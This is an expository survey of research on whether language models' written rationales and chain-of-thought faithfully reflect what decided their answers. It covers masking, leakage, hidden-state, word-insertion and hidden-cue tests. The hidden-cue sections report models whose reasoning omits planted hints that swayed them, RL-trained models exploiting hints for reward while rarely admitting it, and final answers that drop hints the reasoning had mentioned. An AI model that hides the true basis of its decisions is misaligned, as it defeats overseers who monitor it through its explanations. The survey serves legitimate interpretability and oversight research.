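Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the 10, 20 or 30% of tokens that mattered most for one output and measured how much the other got worse, rather than comparing the two sets of scores directly. They masked the training data in the same way and trained a new model on it, since a model trained only on unmasked questions might fail simply because masked ones are unfamiliar. For comparison, they masked the same share of tokens at random.

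They first checked that the scores worked at all. Masking the tokens that mattered for the label lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the tokens that mattered for the rationale did more harm to rationale quality. The effects across outputs went the same way:

- Masking the rationale's most important tokens lowered label accuracy more than random masking, though less than masking the label's own.
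- Masking the label's most important tokens damaged rationale quality more than random masking.

This held on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that T5 passes "a necessary sanity check" for faithful rationales. The second effect is harder to interpret than the first because the quality score again falls and then rises as the rationales get worse. A score below the random one therefore counts as more damage before the turning point, while a score above it counts as more damage afterward.

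### Could two unrelated skills pass both tests?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) were surprised that T5 passed. They suggest that loose thresholds and untested design choices may be responsible. For example, Wiegreffe and colleagues accept a cross-effect that is "notably different from random" without specifying how different. A more basic problem is that a model could probably pass both tests without a shared reason behind its label and rationale.

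T5 writes the label before the rationale, so the rationale can depend on the label itself. In another noise example, the question is where a man would install air conditioning if he wants it while he watches a game. Up to a noise variance of 15, T5 answers "house" and explains that a house is the only place with air conditioning. At 20, it answers "movie theatre" and explains that "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie". The label and the rationale changed together, but the rationale may have changed only because the label did. A separate explainer that received the label "movie theatre" could have written the same rationale without any information about why the classifier chose that label.

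Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much more closely an explanation is connected to the label when the model reads the label first. They trained T5 to produce both outputs with one set of parameters. In one version, the network received its chosen label before it wrote the explanation, and in the other it didn't. A second T5 then predicted the label from the question and the explanation. On CoS-E 1.0, it was right 92.31% of the time if the explainer had received the label and 81.05% if it hadn't. On inference items, the figures were 99.97% and 93.72%. The two outputs were therefore less closely connected when the network only shared parameters between them than when it also read the label.

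Strong noise also damages everything a model does. At noise variances of 20 and above, T5 often can't write a sentence, so both the label and the rationale fail. Two separately trained copies of T5, one for labels and one for rationales, would probably break down at similar noise levels.

Moderate noise, which flips some labels but leaves the text fluent, should be more informative. But the test compares averages over a dataset rather than individual items. If noise flipped the labels of half the questions and ruined the rationales of the other half, both curves would still fall together. Stability is also weak evidence about a rationale's content. In one example, T5 keeps answering "stress" up to a noise variance of 15, and it gives the same rationale at 10 and 15, "a computer is used to talk to people", which doesn't mention stress.

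Wrong labels also lower the quality score, so it can fall when noise is added even if every rationale still matches its label. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested several such scores by using the model's predicted label alone as the rationale. This "rationale" always matches the label, so its score shouldn't depend on whether the label is correct. But the kind of score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used differed by 20 to 28 points between correct and incorrect predictions, depending on the dataset.

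Copying the label can't fully explain the masking test, because the label doesn't depend on the rationale's text, yet masking the words important to the rationale lowers label accuracy. The label and the rationale may share a reason. But the drop may also occur because words like "hamburger" and "friends" matter for almost any task based on this question, whereas random masking often hits words like "a" and "with". Retraining makes the result harder to interpret, because it shows which words a new model needs for each task, and that depends on the dataset as much as on the original model.

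Running both tests on two separate networks would show how much of the result requires a joint model. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained an I→O model and an I→R model, which could serve as this control. If the separate networks also passed, a joint model's passing would be very weak evidence that its label and rationale share a reason. A joint model's failure would still be informative, because if its label collapsed while its rationale stayed the same, the rationale could hardly be explaining the decision.

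### Measuring the overlap in later models

Later studies measured the overlap itself instead of asking only whether it exceeds chance. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, is based on Shapley values. The Shapley value φⱼ of an input token is its average effect on the model's prediction when it joins different subsets of the other tokens. Dividing by the total gives each token's share:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

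When an output is longer than one token, the method averages these shares over the output tokens. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the shares for the explanation. It is 1 if the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to both, and around 0 if the contributions are unrelated.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, including LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, on 100 items from each of five tasks. For explanations requested after the answer, the models' average scores on e-SNLI ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The LLaMA 2 and Mistral models scored below zero before chat training and between 0.13 and 0.18 after it. These scores are consistent with the T5 result, because even a small overlap can beat random masking. Most of the models also did poorly on e-SNLI itself, with accuracies of 21 to 54% where guessing gives 33%, so their answers may have involved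 little reasoning for the explanations to share.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model might produce a consistent answer and explanation using different parameters for each, or contradict itself while using the same parameters for both.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, with over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama 3 models. The models wrote the explanations in response to a second prompt that contained the answer. The researchers scored each token's importance with two attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients (LIG). LIME estimates importance from the model's outputs on many randomly masked copies of the input, and LIG adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the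 real one. The researchers then compared the scores for the answer with those for the explanation, using cosine similarity and Spearman correlation, which uses only the tokens' ranking by importance.

These are the average scores for the larger model on ECQA:

| Comparison | LIME | LIG |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Agreement between answers and explanations is higher with LIME than with LIG when measured by cosine similarity, but more than twice as high with LIG when measured by Spearman correlation. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates better explanations from worse ones more clearly. Still, an agreement score means little unless the reader knows both the attribution method and the measure used to compare the attributions.

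The agreement also depends on which explanation the model writes. Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer. With LIME, the average correlation on ECQA was 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. In one item, the smaller model answered "windy" mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". Its best explanation was that wind fills sails, while its worst emphasized calm seas. The answer was the same, so a low score for one explanation doesn't mean the model can't write a better one.

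Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same agreement scores, differing by about 0.01 at most. This makes sense, because a model can give an accurate account of a mistake. It also means that users can't take high agreement as a sign that an answer is right.

All these comparisons must account for the written label also being an input to the rationale. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that generated tokens are both outputs and inputs to later tokens, so an attribution score has no meaning until one specifies what it is supposed to explain. When T5 writes "having fun is the only thing", the word "fun" could come from the list of choices in the question or from the label "have fun" that T5 has just written. Comparing scores for the question's tokens alone leaves out the label's influence, which may be the larger of the two.

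### Rationales that give the label away

A rationale leaks its label if a reader can tell the label from the rationale alone, as with T5's explanation for "have fun". Hase and colleagues used T5 as the reader and estimated that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They wanted to separate the effect of leakage on simulatability from the effect of the reason given, though they don't consider leakage bad in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious.

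Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), starts with the gain for each item:

gᵢ = 1[correct with input and explanation] − 1[correct with input alone]

Each bracket is 1 if the reader predicts the model's label correctly and 0 otherwise, so gᵢ is −1, 0 or 1. LAS is the average of two averages, one over the items whose explanations leak and one over the rest:

LAS = ½ · (mean gᵢ of leaking items + mean gᵢ of non-leaking items)

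Correcting for leakage can reverse a comparison between explanations. On CoS-E, explanations from the single network that read its label before explaining it made the label easier to predict than human explanations did (92.31% against 90.11%). But their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was −1.31, against 14.73 for the human explanations. The version that didn't read its label scored −7.07, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the reader.

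LAS also has a weakness, because it gives equal weight to the average for explanations that leak the label and the average for those that don't. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score. If all of them leak, the second average doesn't exist and LAS is undefined.

People don't correct for label leakage when they judge explanations. Hase and colleagues collected 902 crowd ratings and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the label from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) correlated poorly with the ratings. A model trained to get high ratings could therefore learn to restate its answer.

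Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed how easily restatement fools the existing scores. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question lists facts about people and horses. The researchers compared such rationales with three artificial kinds:

| Rationale | Quality score | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
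| Human facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The quality score comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues and is given here as a fraction. It is nearly three times as high for the bare answer as for the human facts. REV measures what a rationale adds to a plain restatement of the question and label. It did better in its own paper, *REV* (2022), where irrelevant sentences that happened to contain the label averaged 0.26 on ECQA, against 1.14 for human rationales. REV evidently scores irrelevant sentences of that kind well below human rationales, but not "The answer is True".

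RORA first uses a small model, which can learn giveaways but not much reasoning, to identify the tokens that leak the label. T5 then rewrites those tokens to suit each possible label, and a label predictor trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on the parts that differ. RORA's advantage over the quality score may be smaller in practice than in the table. When Jiang and colleagues scored rationales from four language models, both scores ranked the models in the same order as human raters did.

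In *FRAME*, by contrast, Chan and colleagues require a good score of rationale-label consistency to be highest when the rationale is just the predicted label, because no other rationale can be more consistent with that label. The score should also change when the rationale's meaning changes but not when only its wording does, and it should not depend on the model's accuracy. No existing score met all three requirements.

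On e-SNLI, the type of score that Wiegreffe and colleagues used gave the bare label −1.70, with a large margin of error. Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because a pretrained label predictor already has so much information about the task that the rationale's own contribution is hard to isolate. When they trained networks from scratch only to predict the model's labels, the bare label scored 54.77. But on CoS-E 1.0, replacing the bare label with a different choice changed the older score by 83 points and the newer one by 26.

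The bare label is the best possible rationale by *FRAME*'s standard, which is consistency with the label, and nearly worthless by RORA's, which is new information that supports the label. Both standards are defensible, but neither involves the computation that produced the label. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency alone can't capture faithfulness, because a bare label is perfectly consistent but reveals very little about a model's reasoning.

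### Looking for the stated reason in the hidden states

Even if the label and the rationale depended on exactly the same words, that would not show what the model did with those words. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches a model's hidden states for the reason given in its explanation. Its clearest test uses questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What country is the director of the film *Persona* from?" The model has to get from the film to Ingmar Bergman, and from him to Sweden. It answers first and then explains. A second language model extracts the name given in the explanation, and a technique called Patchscopes translates the hidden states at the film's title into words. If the name appears in any of these translations, the explanation counts as faithful.

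For correct answers, this happened in 48% of cases with the smallest of four models and in 69% with the largest, Gemma 2 27B. This test has an advantage over the earlier ones because those hidden states come before the answer. If "Bergman" is already there, the model didn't work the name out afterwards from "Sweden". But Patchscopes may miss a name that is present, and a name it finds may not have affected the answer. The models also got only 7 to 22% of the questions right, so these results cover explanations for a small and probably easy subset of the questions.

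Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, show how far the hidden states and the written text can diverge. Their models write a rationale first and then a claim that a program can check, such as how the running time of a piece of code grows with its input. They added a term to the training loss:

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and L_claim trains the claim. For L_cons, a simple classifier has to predict the checking program's result from the hidden state averaged over the rationale.

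Without this term, a model can bypass its rationale. In an artificial task, one model made the right claim every time, but the classifier could recover the claim from the rationale's hidden states in only 4.69% of cases. With the term, the classifier recovered it every time. The information in the hidden states also influenced the claim. On an artificial task, replacing the hidden states in an early layer changed the claim in 73 to 89% of cases with the term, compared with 31% for a model trained without it.

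In the code task, the classifier recovered 98.6% of the claims with the extra term and 28.6% without it. But in the examples that the researchers reviewed, about 18% of the written explanations gave the right running time, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. For example, given selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element into place, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length. Its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", followed by the wrong running time.

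This is possible because the hidden state at each word of the rationale can hold information about the code as well as about that word. A classifier can therefore find facts about the code in that state, whatever the rationale's wording. The extra term shapes these states, but only L_LM trains the model to choose words. Raising λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 did not change the text.

Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so the failure was partly built into the experiment. They also use "unfaithful" only to mean that the explanation and the claims describe different algorithms. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such a mismatch, but it does show that a researcher who finds the right information in a rationale's hidden states still has to check what the rationale says.

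## Does the rationale name what actually decided the label?

To check whether a rationale names the real reason for a label, researchers need to know that reason from another source, and they usually don't. In several tests, they therefore supply a reason themselves. They change the input, find the cases where the label also changes, and check whether the new rationale mentions what they changed. These tests measure explanatory faithfulness, so they work whether the rationale comes before or after the label.

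### Inserting a word

The counterfactual test inserts a word into the input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* with two inference items that they gave to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters.

In one item, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behavior, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model chose "neutral". When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it chose "contradiction" with a probability of 97.2%. Its explanation was that warning students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them "exultantly enjoying the field trip". This explanation passes the test because it mentions the inserted word.

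In the other item, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. When "building" became "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation fails because it doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the label. Most readers would accept it anyway, and "entailment" is the correct label.

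Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* and applied it to four designs based on T5-Base. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words from an editor, a second T5 model they trained to fill gaps in a text to suit a given label. Each method supplied up to 16 candidates per item. At least one insertion changed the label for 57 to 67% of the items, depending on the design and dataset. The table shows how often the explanation left out the inserted words in those cases.

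| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, explanation not based on the label | 53.3% | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| One network, explanation based on the label | 48.6% | 85.6% | 73.8% |
| Two networks, explanation not based on the label | 58.3% | 87.5% | 77.4% |
| Two networks, one explanation for each possible label | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.0% |

In the two-network designs, the network that chose the label received the input as well as the explanation, so these designs aren't strict pipelines. No design was consistently better than the others, and results differed much more between datasets than between designs. Using one network for both outputs evidently did little to make these explanations mention the inserted word.

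Atanasova and colleagues tried many insertions on each item, so these percentages measure how often they could find an unfaithful explanation, not how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. An insertion might also change the label by shifting the model's attention to other words, in which case the inserted word is not exactly the reason. They expect this to be rare and think the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway. Their program searched only for the exact words and would have missed a paraphrase, but they read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases.

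They also tested whether the reason in an explanation is enough to produce the label. T5 labeled an item about people talking outside a building "neutral" and wrote, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers made a new item from this explanation, with the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". T5 labeled it "entailment", so the stated reason didn't lead to "neutral" by itself. The original hypothesis also said the people were about to go into their work building, a detail that the premise doesn't support and the explanation leaves out.

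Explanations in e-SNLI often follow templates, so the researchers could convert 39 to 45% of them this way. Of those, 17 to 24% led to a different label. On ComVE, where the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, 23 to 40% led to a different label. This test is stricter than the word-insertion test in one respect, because an explanation can be true and still depend on details of the input that it doesn't repeat.

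### Scores that copying can't raise

A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The copy always contains the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered. The four researchers who wrote the 2025 paper pointed this out in 2024 and proposed comparing words that mattered with words that didn't.

For each insertion, let E be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the size of the shift in the label probabilities:

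C = ½ · Σ |p_after − p_before|

The sum runs over the labels. For "greyish", C is 0.94. The original test and its two correlational successors are then:

- Counterfactual test (CT) = P(E = 1 | D = 1)
- Correlational counterfactual test (CCT) = corr(E, C)
- phi-CCT = corr(E, D)

The CCT needs the probability of every label, which companies often don't provide for their models. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which needs only the labels. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the original test.

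The phi-CCT depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other words that they mention. If k is the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others, then

phi = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √[(k · TPR + FPR) · (k · (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

If a model mentions words regardless of their effect, the two rates are equal and phi is 0. If a model copies everything, the numerator and denominator are both 0 and phi is undefined, so copying no longer gives a good score.

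Here is an invented example. Out of 1,000 insertions, 50 change the label. The explanations mention 30 of those 50 words (60%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%). The counterfactual test gives 0.60, since it ignores the 950. Written with counts, phi is

phi = (30 · 760 − 190 · 20) / √(220 · 780 · 50 · 950) ≈ 0.21

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 insertions change the label and the two rates stay at 60% and 20%. Phi nearly doubles, to about 0.41, because a different share of the insertions changes the label, even though the explanations are exactly as informative as before.

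F-AUROC removes this dependence. It treats each mention as a guess that the word mattered and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The score is the area under the line that runs from the corner (0, 0) through the model's point to the corner (1, 1). For a single point this is

area = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

In the example it is 0.70, however many insertions change the label. Copying the input gives 0.5, the lowest possible score.

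The length of an explanation also affects these scores. Suppose the same model, when asked to be concise, mentions only 30% of the label-changing words but also only 4% of the others:

| Score | Ordinary explanations | Concise explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| phi, 50 label changes in 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| phi, 500 label changes in 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Area for a single point | 0.70 | 0.63 |

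When label changes are rare, phi tends to be higher for concise explanations, because longer ones have many irrelevant words to mention by mistake. Siegel and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's label. Its concise explanations scored as more faithful than its comprehensive ones on both correlational tests. F-AUROC removes the need to choose between the two lengths by using explanations of several lengths from the same model and drawing the outermost line through all the points. In the invented example, the ordinary and concise explanations together give an area of about 0.72.

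None of these formulas changes how a program checks whether an explanation mentions a word. An explanation that uses a synonym still counts as omitting the word, and one that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. Because the tests insert one word at a time, they can also miss a reason the model uses. If the text already settles the label, inserting a second sufficient reason won't change it, even if the model uses both.

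### Do larger models name their reasons more often?

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 34 were pretrained only to continue text, and 41 were also tuned to follow instructions. For each of three datasets (e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE), they used 20,000 insertions of random adjectives and adverbs, taken from the 5% of candidates that a language model scored as most natural. Every model wrote its explanations in both orders. The instruction-tuned models were also tested with five length settings, four with instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no instruction about length.

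Larger models scored higher on F-AUROC than smaller ones in the same family. All the measures rose with a model's accuracy on the tasks, and F-AUROC tracked it most closely.

This is encouraging for users of large models on such tasks, but it doesn't show that larger models are better at reporting how they chose a label. Siegel and colleagues point out that there may be one natural way to solve a commonsense problem. A capable model that solves it that way, and has learned to write plausible explanations, will usually describe its decision correctly even if the explanation isn't based on how it decided. Larger models may also ignore more irrelevant words. A larger share of their label changes would then involve words like "exultantly", which bear on the correct answer and which any good explanation would mention.

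The instruction-tuned models weren't consistently more faithful than the pretrained ones, which imitated the human explanations in their prompts. Much of the difference in faithfulness seems to come from explanation length. Human explanations are shorter than the ones the instruction-tuned models write on e-SNLI and ComVE but longer on ECQA, and the pretrained models copied the human lengths.

Writing the explanation first generally didn't improve accuracy or faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these tasks may not require any reasoning in advance. Label probabilities did tend to be closer to 0 or 1 when the explanation came first. By the time the model predicts the label, the explanation usually supports one of the options, so fewer insertions have a moderate effect.

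Two of their examples from ComVE, where the model has to pick the sentence that makes less sense, show how an explanation can fail whether the model writes it before or after the label. In the label-first example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct initially judged that a sentence saying summers are always rainy made less sense than one saying they are always cold. After the researchers changed "summers" to "tragic summers" in the rainy sentence, the model chose the cold one and explained that summers are typically warm, without mentioning "tragic".

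In the example where the explanation came first, the model had to choose between a sentence about buying "four supermarket tickets" and one about buying "four thether tickets". It wrote that "thether" isn't a recognized word and chose that sentence. After the researchers inserted "irritably" into the supermarket sentence, the model wrote that "thether" must be a typo for "theater" and that supermarket tickets don't exist, so it chose the supermarket sentence. This explanation doesn't mention "irritably" either. But the new label follows from the explanation's claim that "thether" is a typo, so the explanation may well be causally faithful even though it omits the word that changed the label. The explanation about summers can't be causally faithful, because the model wrote it after choosing its label.

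Siegel and colleagues warn against applying the scaling result to situations where a model has reason to conceal the basis for its decision. On commonsense questions, the plausible explanation and the true one rarely conflict, but people who want to oversee a model through its explanations worry most about decisions that a person would disapprove of, such as deceiving a user. The researchers suggest testing models on tasks where a model can get the best score only by using information it has been told to ignore.

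### Hidden cues

Hidden-cue studies come closer to that situation, because the cue shouldn't decide the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues in prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The cues included a pattern in the positions of the correct answers and a suggestion from a supposed expert. They systematically changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

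In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail don't show that a trace is complete. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to gain rewards, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

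Young repeated the six-hint design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and a hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one suggested. The five text hints were influential in 10,276 cases. The sixth hint, which only reordered the choices, rarely worked. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Young checked these judgments with a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

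| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
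| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor's opinion. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds can therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude's check. A bare mention may be enough to alert a user to an undue influence, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

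The figures also depend on the wording of the hints. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference mainly to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage in a hidden-cue study unless they know the exact hint and judge.

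Comparisons between models within a study are more useful. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relationship with the number of active parameters (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. So the scaling trend from the word-insertion tests doesn't hold for these hints. This fits the warning that a capable model's plausible explanations are most likely to be true when the model reaches its answer for the right reasons.

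Models do not always leave out what people would disapprove of, however. They acknowledged the stolen answer key, the most illicit of the hints, more often than any other. This may be partly because Young's version of that hint explicitly told the model to use the information. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

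By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned an influential hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognize in their reasoning. That is possible, but the prompt asked them to select one answer and, as described, did not ask them to explain it. The final answers may have left out the hint simply because they left out most of the reasoning. Either way, developers of classifiers that return a short rationale will often lose the only mention of the hint if they store just the final text and discard the trace.

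### Must a faithful rationale mention the cue?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hidden-cue tests wrongly count incomplete rationales as unfaithful. Many things influence a network's answer, and a short rationale has to leave most of them out, but what it includes may still be true.

The researchers gave three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters questions from three datasets, with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, or black squares marking it. In each setting, when a model switched to the suggested answer, at least 80% of the rationales didn't mention the hint. The researchers then ran other tests on the rationales that didn't mention the hint. In one, they replaced the whole rationale with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the rationales in many settings, and for up to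 60%. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps of the rationale. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the rationales that they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

Zaman and Srivastava take this disagreement as evidence against relying on hidden cues. But replacing a rationale with dots tests causal faithfulness, while a hidden cue tests explanatory faithfulness, so the results can differ even if both tests are sound.

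They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. They sampled 128 outputs per question. If n of these switch to the suggested answer and c of those n mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k outputs mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. For the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For the metadata and black squares, more attempts hardly helped.

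Gemma's high figure is weak reassurance for a user, who normally reads only one output. If every output had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would already give a score of about 0.9. The score also can't fall as k grows, so its rise doesn't show that the hint shaped the reasoning in the outputs that don't mention it. The difference between hints is more informative, since these models' explanations can evidently mention a professor's influence some of the time but almost never mention the influence of black squares.

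The strongest evidence from Zaman and Srivastava comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, r the rationale that the model writes without the hint, and r′ the one it writes with it. If p is the probability of the suggested answer, then, averaging over questions:

- Direct effect = p(x′, r) − p(x, r)
- Indirect effect = p(x, r′) − p(x, r)

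To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the question but keep the rationale written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the question but use the rationale written with it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the rationales didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect for the black squares.

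So a rationale that omits a hint can still help determine the label, because the hint can influence the label through the rationale. The "irritably" example may be a case of this. But the reader still doesn't learn from it that the hint prompted the reasoning, and would need to know this if the professor were wrong or a rival company had planted the hint. Even Zaman and Srivastava consider hidden cues a useful test of what models report.

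The researchers used an unreliable model to judge whether rationales mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on rationales that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

#### Are the tests suitable for language models at all?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make a broader objection. They argue that tests based on altering the input rely on three assumptions that fail for large language models:

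- **The same reasoning produces the same predictions.** A language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a changed label may be due to chance.
- **Similar inputs produce similar decisions.** Changes in spacing or punctuation, even a missing comma, can change a model's answer.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, independently of each other.** A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a review after researchers have removed every word that expresses any.

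Chance is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Siegel and colleagues removed deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable token, and researchers can also repeat each run. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a second run would have shown how many answers change by chance. Any such changes would make the models look less faithful than they are, because the hint would have had no influence for them to acknowledge.

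The objection about sensitivity is more serious for the counterfactual test. Perhaps any adjective in front of "building" would have had the same effect as "greyish". In that case, a true explanation would be that the choice was unstable, with no mention of the building's color. Trying several unrelated words in the same place would help show whether the color mattered. Either way, the model's actual explanation, that sweeping implies being outdoors, misleads the reader.

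The third objection applies mostly to tests that remove words. If a model ignores its input, removing the words it listed won't change the label. The insertion and hidden-cue tests count only cases in which the label changed, so the model must have responded to the input somehow. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that if removing the words an explanation gives as reasons doesn't change the prediction, one can take this as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

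They propose paying more attention to whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's explanation as one argument for a diagnosis and weigh it against others. But they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and anyone who accepts that has a reason to develop better tests where the current ones are flawed. Parcalabescu and Frank object that such tests measure only self-consistency. Even so, the tests are useful, because an explanation that conflicts with the model's own behavior is a problem for its users whatever happened inside the network.

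### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues raise a different problem with hidden cues, which they call a vanishing signal. The test works only if the cue changes a model's answer, and they expect this to happen less often with better models. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In Young's study of open models, though, the hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

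They also criticize tests that insert random words, because the resulting texts are often irrelevant or unnatural. Their alternative, the simulatability test with patient profiles described earlier, uses pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. It checks whether the explanation conveys the model's general criteria, such as the weight it gives to age, not just whether it mentions a particular word.

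The full study covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects including heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped other models predict its answers. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 74.0% to 81.4%. The share of prediction errors removed (NSG) ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues report that Hong and Roth also found positive results with a similar test.

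Some of this gain comes from predictors less often wrongly assuming that a changed record would change the answer. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they made this mistake 17 to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20% with one. An explanation could reduce such mistakes just by making the original answer seem well supported. That would fit the earlier finding that other models' explanations provide most of the same benefit.

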